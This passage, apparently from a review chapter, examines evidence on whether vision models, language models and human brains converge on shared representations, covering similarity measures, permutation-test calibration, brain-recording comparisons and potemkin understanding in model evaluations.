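Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities of all pairs, and found only a very weak trend. They preferred comparing only nearest neighbours, partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

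### Matching pictures to words without examples

Two systems with similar structures may still need to learn to translate between them. Huh and colleagues apply this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart just by looking. Their hypothesis suggests that the person could not do so at once but could soon match what they saw to shapes they knew by touch. They cite a study of blind children who gained sight and learned quickly.

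If the structures are similar enough, a computer might find the translation without any examples. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers tried this with ten categories, such as cats and ships. They averaged a vision model's activations over the pictures in each category and a language model's activations over several phrases about it. They then searched the 3.6 million possible pairings for the one that best preserved the distances between categories, a form of unsupervised alignment. The best vision model was DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. With it, the search correctly matched up to 80% of the categories on one set of pictures and 100% on another, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

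Larger sets of categories were harder to match. For these, the researchers selected categories whose distances already agreed well in the two models, which requires knowing the correct pairing in advance, and accuracy still fell as they added more. Vision and language models therefore arrange some parts of the world alike, but this method can't yet match an arbitrary vocabulary to pictures.

A few paired examples can help a great deal in linking models trained on different inputs. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) used ten pairs to fit a linear map between an existing encoder and a network trained on unpaired text. With this link, a language model scored 66.2 on open questions about physical simulations, compared with 51.3 for vision-language models trained on the same ten pairs. The shared structure evidently carried usable information. But the text network was built for this purpose, so the result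 is weak evidence on whether ordinary models converge on their own.

### Asking a text-only model to "see"

A text-only model may have learned more about how things look than its representation of a short caption shows. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3, a family of text-only models, with a cue to "see" or "hear" what the caption described. The model wrote another 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its activations over that text. They compared the nearest neighbours in these averaged representations with those in DINOv2, a vision model, and BEATs, a model trained only on sounds. In the largest Qwen3 model they tested, "see" raised the overlap with DINOv2 and lowered the overlap with BEATs, while "hear" did the reverse.

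One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a fried-rice dish. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" cue, the model described rice, omelette and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other foods.

The cue worked only through the text the model then wrote. When the researchers measured the activations without letting the model write, adding a cue lowered the overlap. Removing sensory words from the generated text also lowered the overlap. So did adding random visual words to the captions, so the details have to suit the scene. The generated text in effect serves as a better caption, which fits an earlier finding by Huh and colleagues that more detailed captions increase the overlap.

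This result resembles the difference between rating and listing, where models captured the emotional side of a word in their ratings but seldom included it in their lists. The result concerns what a model has learned about appearances from text, since the model receives no pictures. The practical benefit was also small. Prompting Qwen3 to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1 when it answered questions about pictures from captions alone.

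### Language and action

Text and photographs record the world for an observer, but people also learn by acting in it. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026), Milano and Nolfi trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid world by having it copy demonstrations. Its representations of words started out identical, so it could tell the words apart only by learning which movements they called for.

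The researchers then compared how the agent and several other models represented the same 108 instructions. When they looked at each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours, the agent's overlap with three large language models was about 0.7. The researchers take this as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

A simpler possible explanation is how the instructions are built. Each combines one of six action phrases, one of six colours and one of three objects, so it differs from exactly 12 others in only one part. Two programs could understand nothing and still overlap by counting the parts that instructions share and breaking ties at random. The last column below shows their average overlap.

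| Neighbours compared | Chance | Agent and Llama | Two programs that count shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The agent and Llama, one of the language models, agreed less than these programs would at every list length. Shared words do not guarantee a high score, since the agent's overlap with two other models, CLIP and BERT, was only 0.31 and 0.35 at 15 neighbours. But Milano and Nolfi's controls, random vectors and shuffled sentences, do not rule out shared words as the explanation. They list the small, closed vocabulary among the study's limitations. A better test would use instructions that share no words but call for the same movements.

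### How unrelated models can look alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two networks with nothing in common often score well above zero on a measure of similarity, though they should score zero. They also show that the score rises with the size of the networks, which matters because the argument for convergence depends on larger models being more alike.

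Part of the increase comes from width, the number of units in a layer. CKA in effect compares every unit of one network with every unit of the other. Two unrelated units seldom have a correlation of exactly zero over a limited set of items, and CKA adds up squared values, so positive and negative accidents cannot cancel. If all units vary equally and independently, the expected total is

d_A d_B / (n − 1)

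where d_A and d_B are the numbers of units and n is the number of items. CKA then divides by a total for each network, but this does not remove the problem. For two networks of d units that contain nothing but independent noise, the score comes out near d/(n + d). With 1,000 items, that is about 0.09 for networks of 100 units and 0.8 for networks of 4,000. Units in real networks are far from independent, which usually makes the effect smaller.

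Deeper models also tend to get higher scores by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 accidental scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two lists of k neighbours, drawn from n items, are unrelated, the expected fraction of neighbours they share is k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,001, this is 1%. This chance level does not depend on the number of units, but choosing the best pair of layers still raises the score.

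Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which works like the label shuffling in the study of monkeys and people. They shuffle the captions, compare all the layers again and record the highest score. The shuffle has to be the same for every layer. From a few hundred shuffles, they take as their threshold τ the score that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. For measures with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

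(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose that a CKA score is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.45, while a neighbour overlap is 0.16 and its threshold is 0.02. The calibrated scores are 0.09 and 0.14, so the measure with the lower raw score shows more agreement beyond chance. (These numbers are invented.)

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. After calibration, the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the apparent global convergence came largely from the models' width and depth, but that more capable models do agree more on which items are neighbours. They call this narrower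 claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

### Shared relations, different distances

CKA uses all pairs of items and depends on how similar each pair is, whereas neighbour overlap uses only close pairs and ignores their exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues separated these two differences with a measure that covers the whole set of items but, like neighbour overlap, ignores exact distances.

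The measure builds a tree for each model by linking the two closest items, then repeatedly adding the shortest link that connects two separate groups, until n − 1 links connect all n items. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. The researchers conclude that models also converge on global relations.

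However, the tree is less global than this suggests, because it always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may help explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

The results on distance are clearer. The researchers gave full credit for a shared neighbour or link only if both models assigned it the same distance, after adjusting for overall scale. Under a lenient rule, where a 10% difference in distance reduced the credit by about 9%, neighbour overlap fell to 86% of its original value. Under a stricter rule, where the same difference reduced the credit by about 61%, it fell to 39%. The fall alone proves little, because a stricter rule can only lower the score. But larger models' tendency to agree more also weakened as the rule became stricter, and the tree measure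 showed the same pattern.

Two models may therefore agree that a tulip is among the things most like a rose but disagree about how much more like a rose a tulip is than a lemon is. This matters when comparing models with people, because similarity ratings measure how alike things are as well as which things are most alike.

### How much agreement is left?

A permutation test can show that agreement exceeds chance, but judging whether the agreement is large takes other comparisons, such as those in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026). On the Wikipedia pictures, a recent vision model and a recent language model had a neighbour overlap of 0.14, while two vision models had 0.54. On pictures with cleaner and more informative captions, vision and language models reached just over 0.3, still well below the figure of about 0.5 for models that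 take the same kind of input.

The best pairs of separately trained models had more neighbour overlap than the picture and text halves of CLIP, even though CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. Neighbour overlap is therefore an imperfect guide to how well two representations work together.

The link with capability is also less certain because, as Herbst and colleagues report, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the original trend did not extend to newer language models. In Herbst and colleagues' own test of 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a broad knowledge test and its overlap with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Scores on mathematical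 word problems did not correlate significantly with the overlap. Greater capability may bring a language model closer to vision models mainly when it means knowing more about the world.

*Back into Plato's Cave* also found that the overlap falls when researchers add more pictures but still compare only the ten nearest. The ten pictures nearest to a rose may be various flowers in a set of 1,000, but all roses in a set of a million. Two models must then agree much more finely to have the same ten.

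### What could the models be converging on?

Some of the agreement between models comes from the pictures themselves rather than from a shared grasp of reality. Schnaus and colleagues found that even raw pixels and untrained networks aligned slightly with a language model. They suggest this is because related categories often have similar colours in photographs. Many animals, for example, appear against green landscapes. A permutation test does not remove this kind of agreement, because shuffling the captions breaks the link between animals and green backgrounds along with every other link.

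Training on language may also bring vision models closer to language models. In the original study, CLIP, which learned from captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did, and further training on classifying pictures reduced the alignment. Language in training cannot explain all of the alignment, since DINOv2, which trained without captions, also aligns with language models. But the test also depends on captions, and the people who wrote them chose what to mention.

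A third explanation, from *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026), is that a model represents each item roughly as a weighted sum of a few attributes. A rose might be "flower" plus "red" plus "thorny". Models share the same attributes but weight them differently. A rose and a tulip have several attributes in common, so any good model places them close together, but the exact distance depends on the weights. This would explain why models agree more on which items are neighbours than on how far apart they are.

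The researchers support this account by using sparse autoencoders to extract attribute-like features, which often agree better between vision and language models than the original activations do. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. They attribute this to noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that occurs four times as often would have half the noise. Spot checks with everyday words may therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

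Philosophical critics object to inferring from the alignment between models that their representations capture reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It points out that the mathematical argument gets identical statistics for every sensor by assuming that no sensor loses information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another.

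### From models to people

Huh and colleagues also made one direct comparison with human perception. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within a few pixels of each other in photographs, and arranged the colours so that those often found together were close. The layout roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences, and so did layouts of 20 colour words from two language models. This suggests that a learner can recover part of the structure of human colour perception from statistics alone.

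But those statistics came from human sources. Ordinary cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes, and leave out the ultraviolet that bees can see. People also chose what to photograph and invented the colour words. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want AI to reason and perform as people do, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. If models agree because they all learned from human records, their agreement is poor evidence that every good learner would represent the world as they do.

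Agreement between models is also poor evidence that they agree with people. Suppose a vision model and a language model share three of their ten nearest neighbours of "rose", and a person shares three with the language model. The person and the vision model may still share none. Only a direct comparison with people can rule this out. In the comparisons so far, larger models were not always more human-like.

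A stronger test would include people in the comparison. Researchers could collect human similarity judgments for the same 1,024 pictures, measure each model's neighbour overlap with people, and compare it with the overlap in shuffled data. The overlap between two groups of people would serve as the ceiling. To find out whether models converge because of the world itself or because of the human record of it, researchers could include a model trained on data that people neither described nor selected, such as continuous recordings from chemical sensors.

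Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives little reason to expect models to understand what their training data leaves out, which is where they most need help. Photographs and text both contain a lot about the shape and colour of roses, so models trained on either may come to agree about those, but neither contains the scent.

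## Can the human brain serve as the standard of comparison?

A person's brain responds to the scent of a rose, which photographs and text leave out, and researchers can measure part of that response. Unlike similarity ratings, brain recordings also don't depend on what people can report. Comparing a model with a brain could therefore test more directly whether the two represent a rose alike. But the recordings would have to capture the concept of a rose, and researchers would have to know which part of the brain to compare with the model.

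### What the instruments pick up

Most studies of healthy people use fMRI, which is coarse in time as well as in space because it measures blood flow, which changes over several seconds. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) describes two fMRI datasets that many language studies have used. In one, people read short passages and the scanner took one picture after each sentence, so the responses to individual words are mixed together. In the other, people listened to stories while the scanner took a picture every two seconds, long enough for a speaker to say several words.

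Electrodes on the surface of the brain can measure the response to each word separately. Surgeons implant them only for medical reasons, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures, so researchers can't choose where they go. The electrode dataset that Feghhi and colleagues describe covers five patients, and 47 of its 97 electrodes were in one patient.

In monkeys, researchers can record small groups of neurons in the areas they choose, but they often analyse only the groups that respond most consistently. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* began with 1,718 groups. About 70% of them responded to speech more consistently than chance, though many did so only barely, and the main speech analysis kept 404. A model's score on those groups may not hold for the neurons that were too noisy to include.

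Monkeys also lack many human concepts. Wang (2026) reports in *Visual Categorization* that they can apply a rule such as animate versus inanimate to new pictures but fail on categories that come from culture. In this respect, they behave more like networks trained on images alone than like people. A monkey's brain may therefore be a good standard for how an AI represents an object's shape, but not for whether it understands the object's cultural meaning.

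How well a model matches the brain also depends on what the animal is doing. Researchers usually record while monkeys look passively at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares 38 models with recordings from two monkeys, made both during passive viewing and while the monkeys had to tell objects apart, and reports a weaker match during the task.

### How high could a score go?

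The same neuron responds a little differently each time a monkey sees the same picture, and no model can predict that random variation. Researchers therefore estimate how repeatable the responses are by splitting the repetitions into two halves and correlating them. They then correct the model's score:

corrected r = r / √(R₁R₂)

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two systems. Suppose that r is 0.42, the neuron's reliability is 0.49, and the model always gives the same output, so its reliability is 1. The corrected correlation is 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. Squaring it gives 36% of the explainable variation, compared with about 18% before the correction.

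The correction is larger for noisier neurons. With a reliability of 0.04, it would multiply the correlation, and any error in it, by five. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) used this formula in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, but they averaged the responses to 50 presentations of each picture and kept only recording sites with a reliability above 0.7.

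Another way to set the human ceiling is to measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos to compare people in pairs and to compare each person with the average of the other nine. The second ceiling was much higher because averaging removes much of the noise. When scored by linear predictivity, the best vision models reached or passed the pairwise ceiling in almost every visual area. But that ceiling is low partly because a single person's scan is a noisy predictor, so reaching it doesn't necessarily mean that a model resembles a human brain as closely as another human brain does.

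A model can also account for a high percentage of the explainable variation while explaining little of the total. In an influential 2021 study, GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in the passage-reading data. When Feghhi and colleagues tested the same model on the same recordings with a stricter method and no correction for noise, it explained between 3% and 4% of the variation.

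### Where does the brain keep a concept?

According to theories of grounded cognition, a person's concept of a rose consists largely of activity in the brain systems used to see, smell and grip roses. Other researchers argue that the brain stores concepts in an abstract form, separate from the senses. Supporters of this view often point to the anterior temporal lobe. In semantic dementia, which damages this area, patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, whether they see them, hear them or read their names. The "hub-and-spoke" theory combines the two ideas. Sensory and motor regions hold particular features, such as the scent and the thorns, and the anterior temporal lobe is the hub that ties them together.

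Brain scans alone can't easily settle the dispute. If motor areas become active when someone reads the word "kick", that activity could be part of the word's meaning or a result of having already understood it. The studies of colour knowledge in blind and sighted people best fit a combined theory, because sighted people appeared to have one form of colour knowledge from the senses and another from language.

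How to interpret a model's score depends on which theory one accepts. If the concept of a rose is mainly sensory, a text-only model could closely match the brain's language regions and still lack most of the concept. If the hub holds the essential part, a poor match with the regions for smell would matter much less. Language regions may also be the wrong regions to compare a model with, if the meaning they build is as shallow as some researchers think.

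Testing the hub directly is difficult but may become easier. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* found that the front part of monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex corresponds better to the human anterior temporal lobe than to a well-known human face area. Recordings from neurons in this part of the monkey brain could show how a hub responds to pictures, though not to words.

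### The case for comparing models with brains

Models can predict a good deal of brain activity without being trained on brain data. Image-recognition networks account for about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, according to *Reverse Predictivity*, a 2025 preprint. Networks can also predict how training changes these responses. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* trained 660 models on a task that monkeys had learned and kept the 208 that performed as well as the monkeys. Some of these reproduced the changes that training had made in the monkeys' IT cortex.

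Brains seem to share the features that many models have in common. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* broke down the similarity judgments of 162 models into dimensions and counted how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Models with more of the common dimensions predicted IT responses better, with a correlation of 0.74. This somewhat supports the idea that the visual world leads brains and models to the same features.

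For language, *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2026) used multilingual models to predict fMRI responses in speakers of 21 languages. Predictors fitted on some languages also worked on others without further fitting, which should not happen if the match depended on the sound or spelling of particular words. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* tested for other possible flaws in such comparisons. It found that the correlations with brain activity remained with fewer dimensions and with new measures of similarity, and that they were specific to models trained on human language.

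Only a small part of a language model may be responsible for its match with the brain. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) found that 1–3% of a model's dimensions predicted the brain activity of people listening to speech as well as the full model did. The same dimensions worked for people whose data had not been used to find them, and they were not the dimensions along which the model's own activity varied most. A model can therefore score highly even if the rest of it differs greatly from the brain.

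### Predicting the brain without understanding the text

Feghhi and colleagues asked how much of the match between language models and brains has to do with language. They re-examined the three datasets from the 2021 study, which had randomly split the recordings into one set for fitting the predictor and another for testing it. Recordings made close together in time resemble one another, whatever the person is reading. If the recordings for the second and fourth sentences of a passage are in the fitting set, a program can predict the recording for the third well just by copying those two.

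Feghhi and colleagues wrote a program that used only which passage each recording came from and how close together the recordings were. In the data from two passage-reading experiments, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63% in the second. The random split had even misled researchers about which parts of the model were most brain-like. The middle layers had predicted brain activity worst with the random split, but they predicted it best when Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages together.

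With the stricter split, they added simple features one after another and measured how much of GPT2-XL's predictive success each set could account for.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Also the words, each with one fixed meaning | 81% | 90% |
| Also the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| Also sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

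In the electrode data, a word's position in its sentence was enough to explain 82% of the model's success. In the story data, GPT2-XL did no better than chance. In the passage data, sentence length and position explained nearly all the success of an untrained version of the model, which some researchers had taken as a sign that the model's design was brain-like. A follow-up, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), examined more models and methods and identified word rate, the number of words per unit of time, as another confound.

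These results weaken the claim that GPT2-XL processes sentences as people do, but they don't remove the match altogether. Fixed word meanings are a more substantial basis for a match than sentence length, and agreement about word meanings is what matters for checking a model's concept of a rose. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* came to a similar conclusion by altering the sentences the model received. Feghhi and colleagues also note that they did not analyse datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features might make more difference.

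Word position remains a problem for the studies that found a match after adding controls. The results in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* depended on the models receiving each word's position. The models may need this information to work out what a sentence means, or it may only help them track position.

### Who brought whom?

Word meanings can't explain how people tell "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" from "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment", because the words are the same. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) studied sentences like these in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor). They wrote 108 sentences in six groups. The sentences in each group shared most of their words, but some added details, some replaced a word and some swapped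 the roles.

Thirty people read every sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner. The researchers used RSA to compare the similarities between sentences in the brain with those in several models. One model averaged the vectors of the words and ignored their order. Five others were transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and their average is the second result in the table below. Another represented each sentence as a graph of who does what. A hybrid used GPT-4 to label the role of each word and compared the words role by role. The researchers also had 502 other people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the correlations for the 918 sentence pairs within groups.

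| | Brain's language network | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers | −0.05 | 0.66 |
| Graph | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Hybrid | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, asked for ratings | – | 0.84 |
| People's ratings | about 0 | – |

The negative correlations arose because the models treated sentences with swapped roles as nearly the same, while the brain did not. When the researchers included all 5,778 sentence pairs, most of which shared few words, transformers did about as well as the average of word vectors and both correlations were positive, so a study with ordinary sentences would have missed the problem.

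Dolan (2026) reports in *Human brains track who did what to whom* that the researchers registered their main predictions in advance. They later lowered the required score on attention checks from 75% to 70%, which added only one participant.

The study does not show that language models confuse the cameraman with the director. GPT-4's ratings were the closest to people's, and the hybrid relied on GPT-4 to find the roles. Fodor and colleagues say that transformers can represent this information, but claim that they do not combine it with word meanings into a whole the way the brain does. The transformers tested were also far from the strongest models of 2026.

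The last row of the table is a problem for using the brain as the standard. People's ratings agreed very well with one another, with a reliability of 0.95, but had almost no correlation with the brain recordings. A model that copied human judgments perfectly would therefore score about zero against the brain, below the hybrid. Noise in the scans can't fully explain this, because the other models' scores against the same scans differed clearly. The patterns in these voxels seem to reflect something other than how alike people think two sentences are, and it isn't obvious whether a model with human understanding should match those patterns or people's ratings.

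### Can a brain predict the model?

A model can predict a brain well and still contain much that the brain lacks, because linear predictivity ignores extra features. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar therefore also tested how well the brain predicts the model in *Reverse Predictivity* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of artificial neural networks with neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys. The researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds, and another 300 in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. For each unit in a network, they tested how well a weighted sum of the recorded IT neurons' activity could predict the unit's activity. Networks that predicted the neurons well often had many units that the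 neurons could not predict. When the researchers compared two monkeys, each animal's neurons predicted the other's about equally well.

The electrodes sample only a tiny part of IT cortex, so the missing features might exist in neurons that nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys is meant to address this, since it involves equally limited samples, but it only partly does so. If a feature is rare in every monkey's IT cortex, both samples could miss it and still predict each other well.

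The units that the neurons can predict also seem to matter more for explaining behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) reports that these units were better than the least predictable units at predicting how well people and monkeys told objects apart. A network may therefore share a core set of useful features with the brain and also have features of its own.

Training can reduce the mismatch. Kostousov and colleagues trained an image network to concentrate its activity in fewer dimensions. As a result, monkey neurons could predict 29% of the network's variation, up from 12%, but the network became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. Reverse prediction is no better than forward prediction as a sole standard, because a network could score well by keeping only a few features that the brain also has. Ruling that out requires scores in both directions.

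### Matching one brain area but not the others

Höfling and colleagues tested 47 vision models against the brain recordings of people watching videos. In most brain areas, several very different models practically tied for first place, so the ranking did not show which kind of model was most like the brain. The researchers found another way to separate models with similar scores.

A brain area also has a characteristic pattern of similarity to other areas. For example, one person's V1, the first visual area, might match another person's V1 closely, the next area a little less and the areas that recognise faces hardly at all. Höfling and colleagues measured this pattern for each area with RSA and found that it was very stable from person to person. In six early and neighbouring areas, the pattern also resembled that of the nerve connections in scans of 1,065 other people.

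No model reproduced these patterns as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models, had the highest scores overall but reproduced the patterns poorly for most areas. A model layer that matches V1 and the later areas equally well may be useful for predicting V1, but V1 itself does not do what those later areas do. The model may have the right features but keep those of several brain areas in a single layer. It would then differ from the brain in organisation, though not necessarily in what it can represent.

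Models can also match the brain through the wrong visual features. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match between networks and human vision to texture-like features rather than the overall shape of objects. A network could then respond to the look of a rose's petals in any arrangement, whereas people also need the right arrangement to see a rose. This is a natural version of the problem with added pixels and patches. Even textures are not fully shared. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) report that networks' representations of textures do not line up with what people perceive.

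Experiments that intervene can reveal differences between models that prediction misses. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026) describes leading vision models that seemed to predict the responses of monkey neurons equally well. When researchers used each model to generate images that would drive the neurons' firing to chosen levels, some models did better than others. To control a neuron, a model has to be right about images made specifically to test it, not just about a collection of photographs.

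Illusions are useful for a similar reason. After someone watches movement in one direction for a while, a stationary object can seem to be in a slightly different place. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Kar (2026) found that the position signal in monkeys' IT cortex shifts in the way people report, even though the image has not changed. Standard networks and recent video models represented the object's position accurately but did not show the shift. In this case the brain recordings agree with human experience, and the models differ from it because they are accurate.

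### Does predicting the brain explain it?

In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body as well. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), well-funded teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in networks trained directly on large amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that have released or begun building such models.

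Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, argues that neuroscientists can't simply wait for better AI models to resemble brains, even though the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests that they will. For the last ten years, networks have explained only about half of the variation in IT neurons, and larger training sets have not closed the gap. Mineault cites a study in which image networks became worse at predicting these neurons once their accuracy on a standard test passed roughly 70%. In another, models came to behave more like people as their training data grew, but their match with neurons levelled off. Mineault accepts that brains and networks converge to a large extent, but proposes studying where they diverge because the differences may help explain why brains are so robust.

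Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that a match between a language model's activity and the brain's can rule out some hypotheses about how the brain works. But it can't identify a single mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce matching activity. Murphy was replying to Nastase and colleagues, who acknowledge that a match does not establish a shared algorithm but still suggest that language models may work by the same principles as brains.

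A close match between a model and the brain can suggest the wrong explanation. Language models predict activity in the human visual cortex when people look at pictures, which led some researchers to propose that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) ran the same comparison on monkeys, who have no language, and found much the same pattern. The match in people could therefore also have a cause other than language.

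Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They propose finding the strictest kind of mapping that still works well between two animals' brains, then using the same kind in both directions between a brain and a model. A looser mapping might hide real differences, and a stricter one would fail even between two animals. In tests with simulated networks, mice and people, the mapping they chose predicted responses accurately and still distinguished one brain area from another. They conclude that a mapping can predict well and still be a strict test of mechanism. However, the quality of the recordings limits any such mapping.

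### A useful standard, but not a complete one

How good a standard the brain is depends on what the model is for. Höfling and colleagues distinguish between a tool for predicting a brain area's responses and a model of how that area works. Someone who wants to predict how a patient's visual cortex will respond to an image needs only the tool. It is sensible to train that tool on brain recordings, although its high score would then no longer be evidence that networks come to resemble brains on their own.

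Brain recordings are most useful for checking whether a model represents the world as people do when researchers use them to test a specific difference. For example, researchers could have people smell roses, lemons and soap, and record from brain regions that process odours. Suppose the similarities between the responses to these odours were stable from person to person. If the model's representations of roses, lemons and soap had a different pattern of similarities, that would be good evidence that the model lacks part of the human concept. If the patterns matched, the model would have recovered how similar those odours are to one another in people's brains.

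Even a perfect match in that experiment would leave most of the concept untested. It would not show whether the model connects the scent with a fading flower, a lover or a grave, because those connections depend on other parts of the brain, and perhaps on no single part. Researchers also couldn't combine results from every region into a complete test, because they can't yet record most of the brain's neurons and don't agree on which activity makes up a concept.

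## Do correct answers show that a model understands as people do?

Teachers judge whether a student understands fractions from the answers to perhaps twenty exam questions, and they assume that a student who does well understands all the other fractions too. AI developers test models in much the same way, often with exams written for people. But a high score means the same for a model as for a student only if the two misunderstand things in similar ways.

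### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that exams can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the possible ways, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example can expose the mistake.

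In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which the statement

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

holds for every interpretation f that a person could have. In other words, nobody who answers these questions correctly can still have the concept wrong.

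Leap years are a simple example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose people get this wrong in only two ways. Some think every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and others think a year ending in 00 never is.

| Leap year? | Correct answer | "Every fourth year" | "Never if it ends in 00" | A program that memorised 1900 and 2000 |
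|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2000 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2100 | no | yes | no | yes |

For people, 1900 and 2000 form a keystone set, because each misunderstanding gives the wrong answer for one of them. The program gets both right but otherwise treats every fourth year as a leap year, so it is wrong about 2100. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages that were only façades, if it answers a whole keystone set correctly but still has the concept wrong. An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

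Without that assumption, a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should still get about 95% of the exam's other questions right, but its score doesn't guarantee that it can use the same concepts in other ways. Researchers already accept this limit for simpler programs, and don't conclude that a program understands vision when it reads X-rays well. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that people who build tests for language models justify the claim that each test measures what it is meant to measure (its construct validity), and that they analyse the models' errors.

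### Models that can define a concept but not apply it

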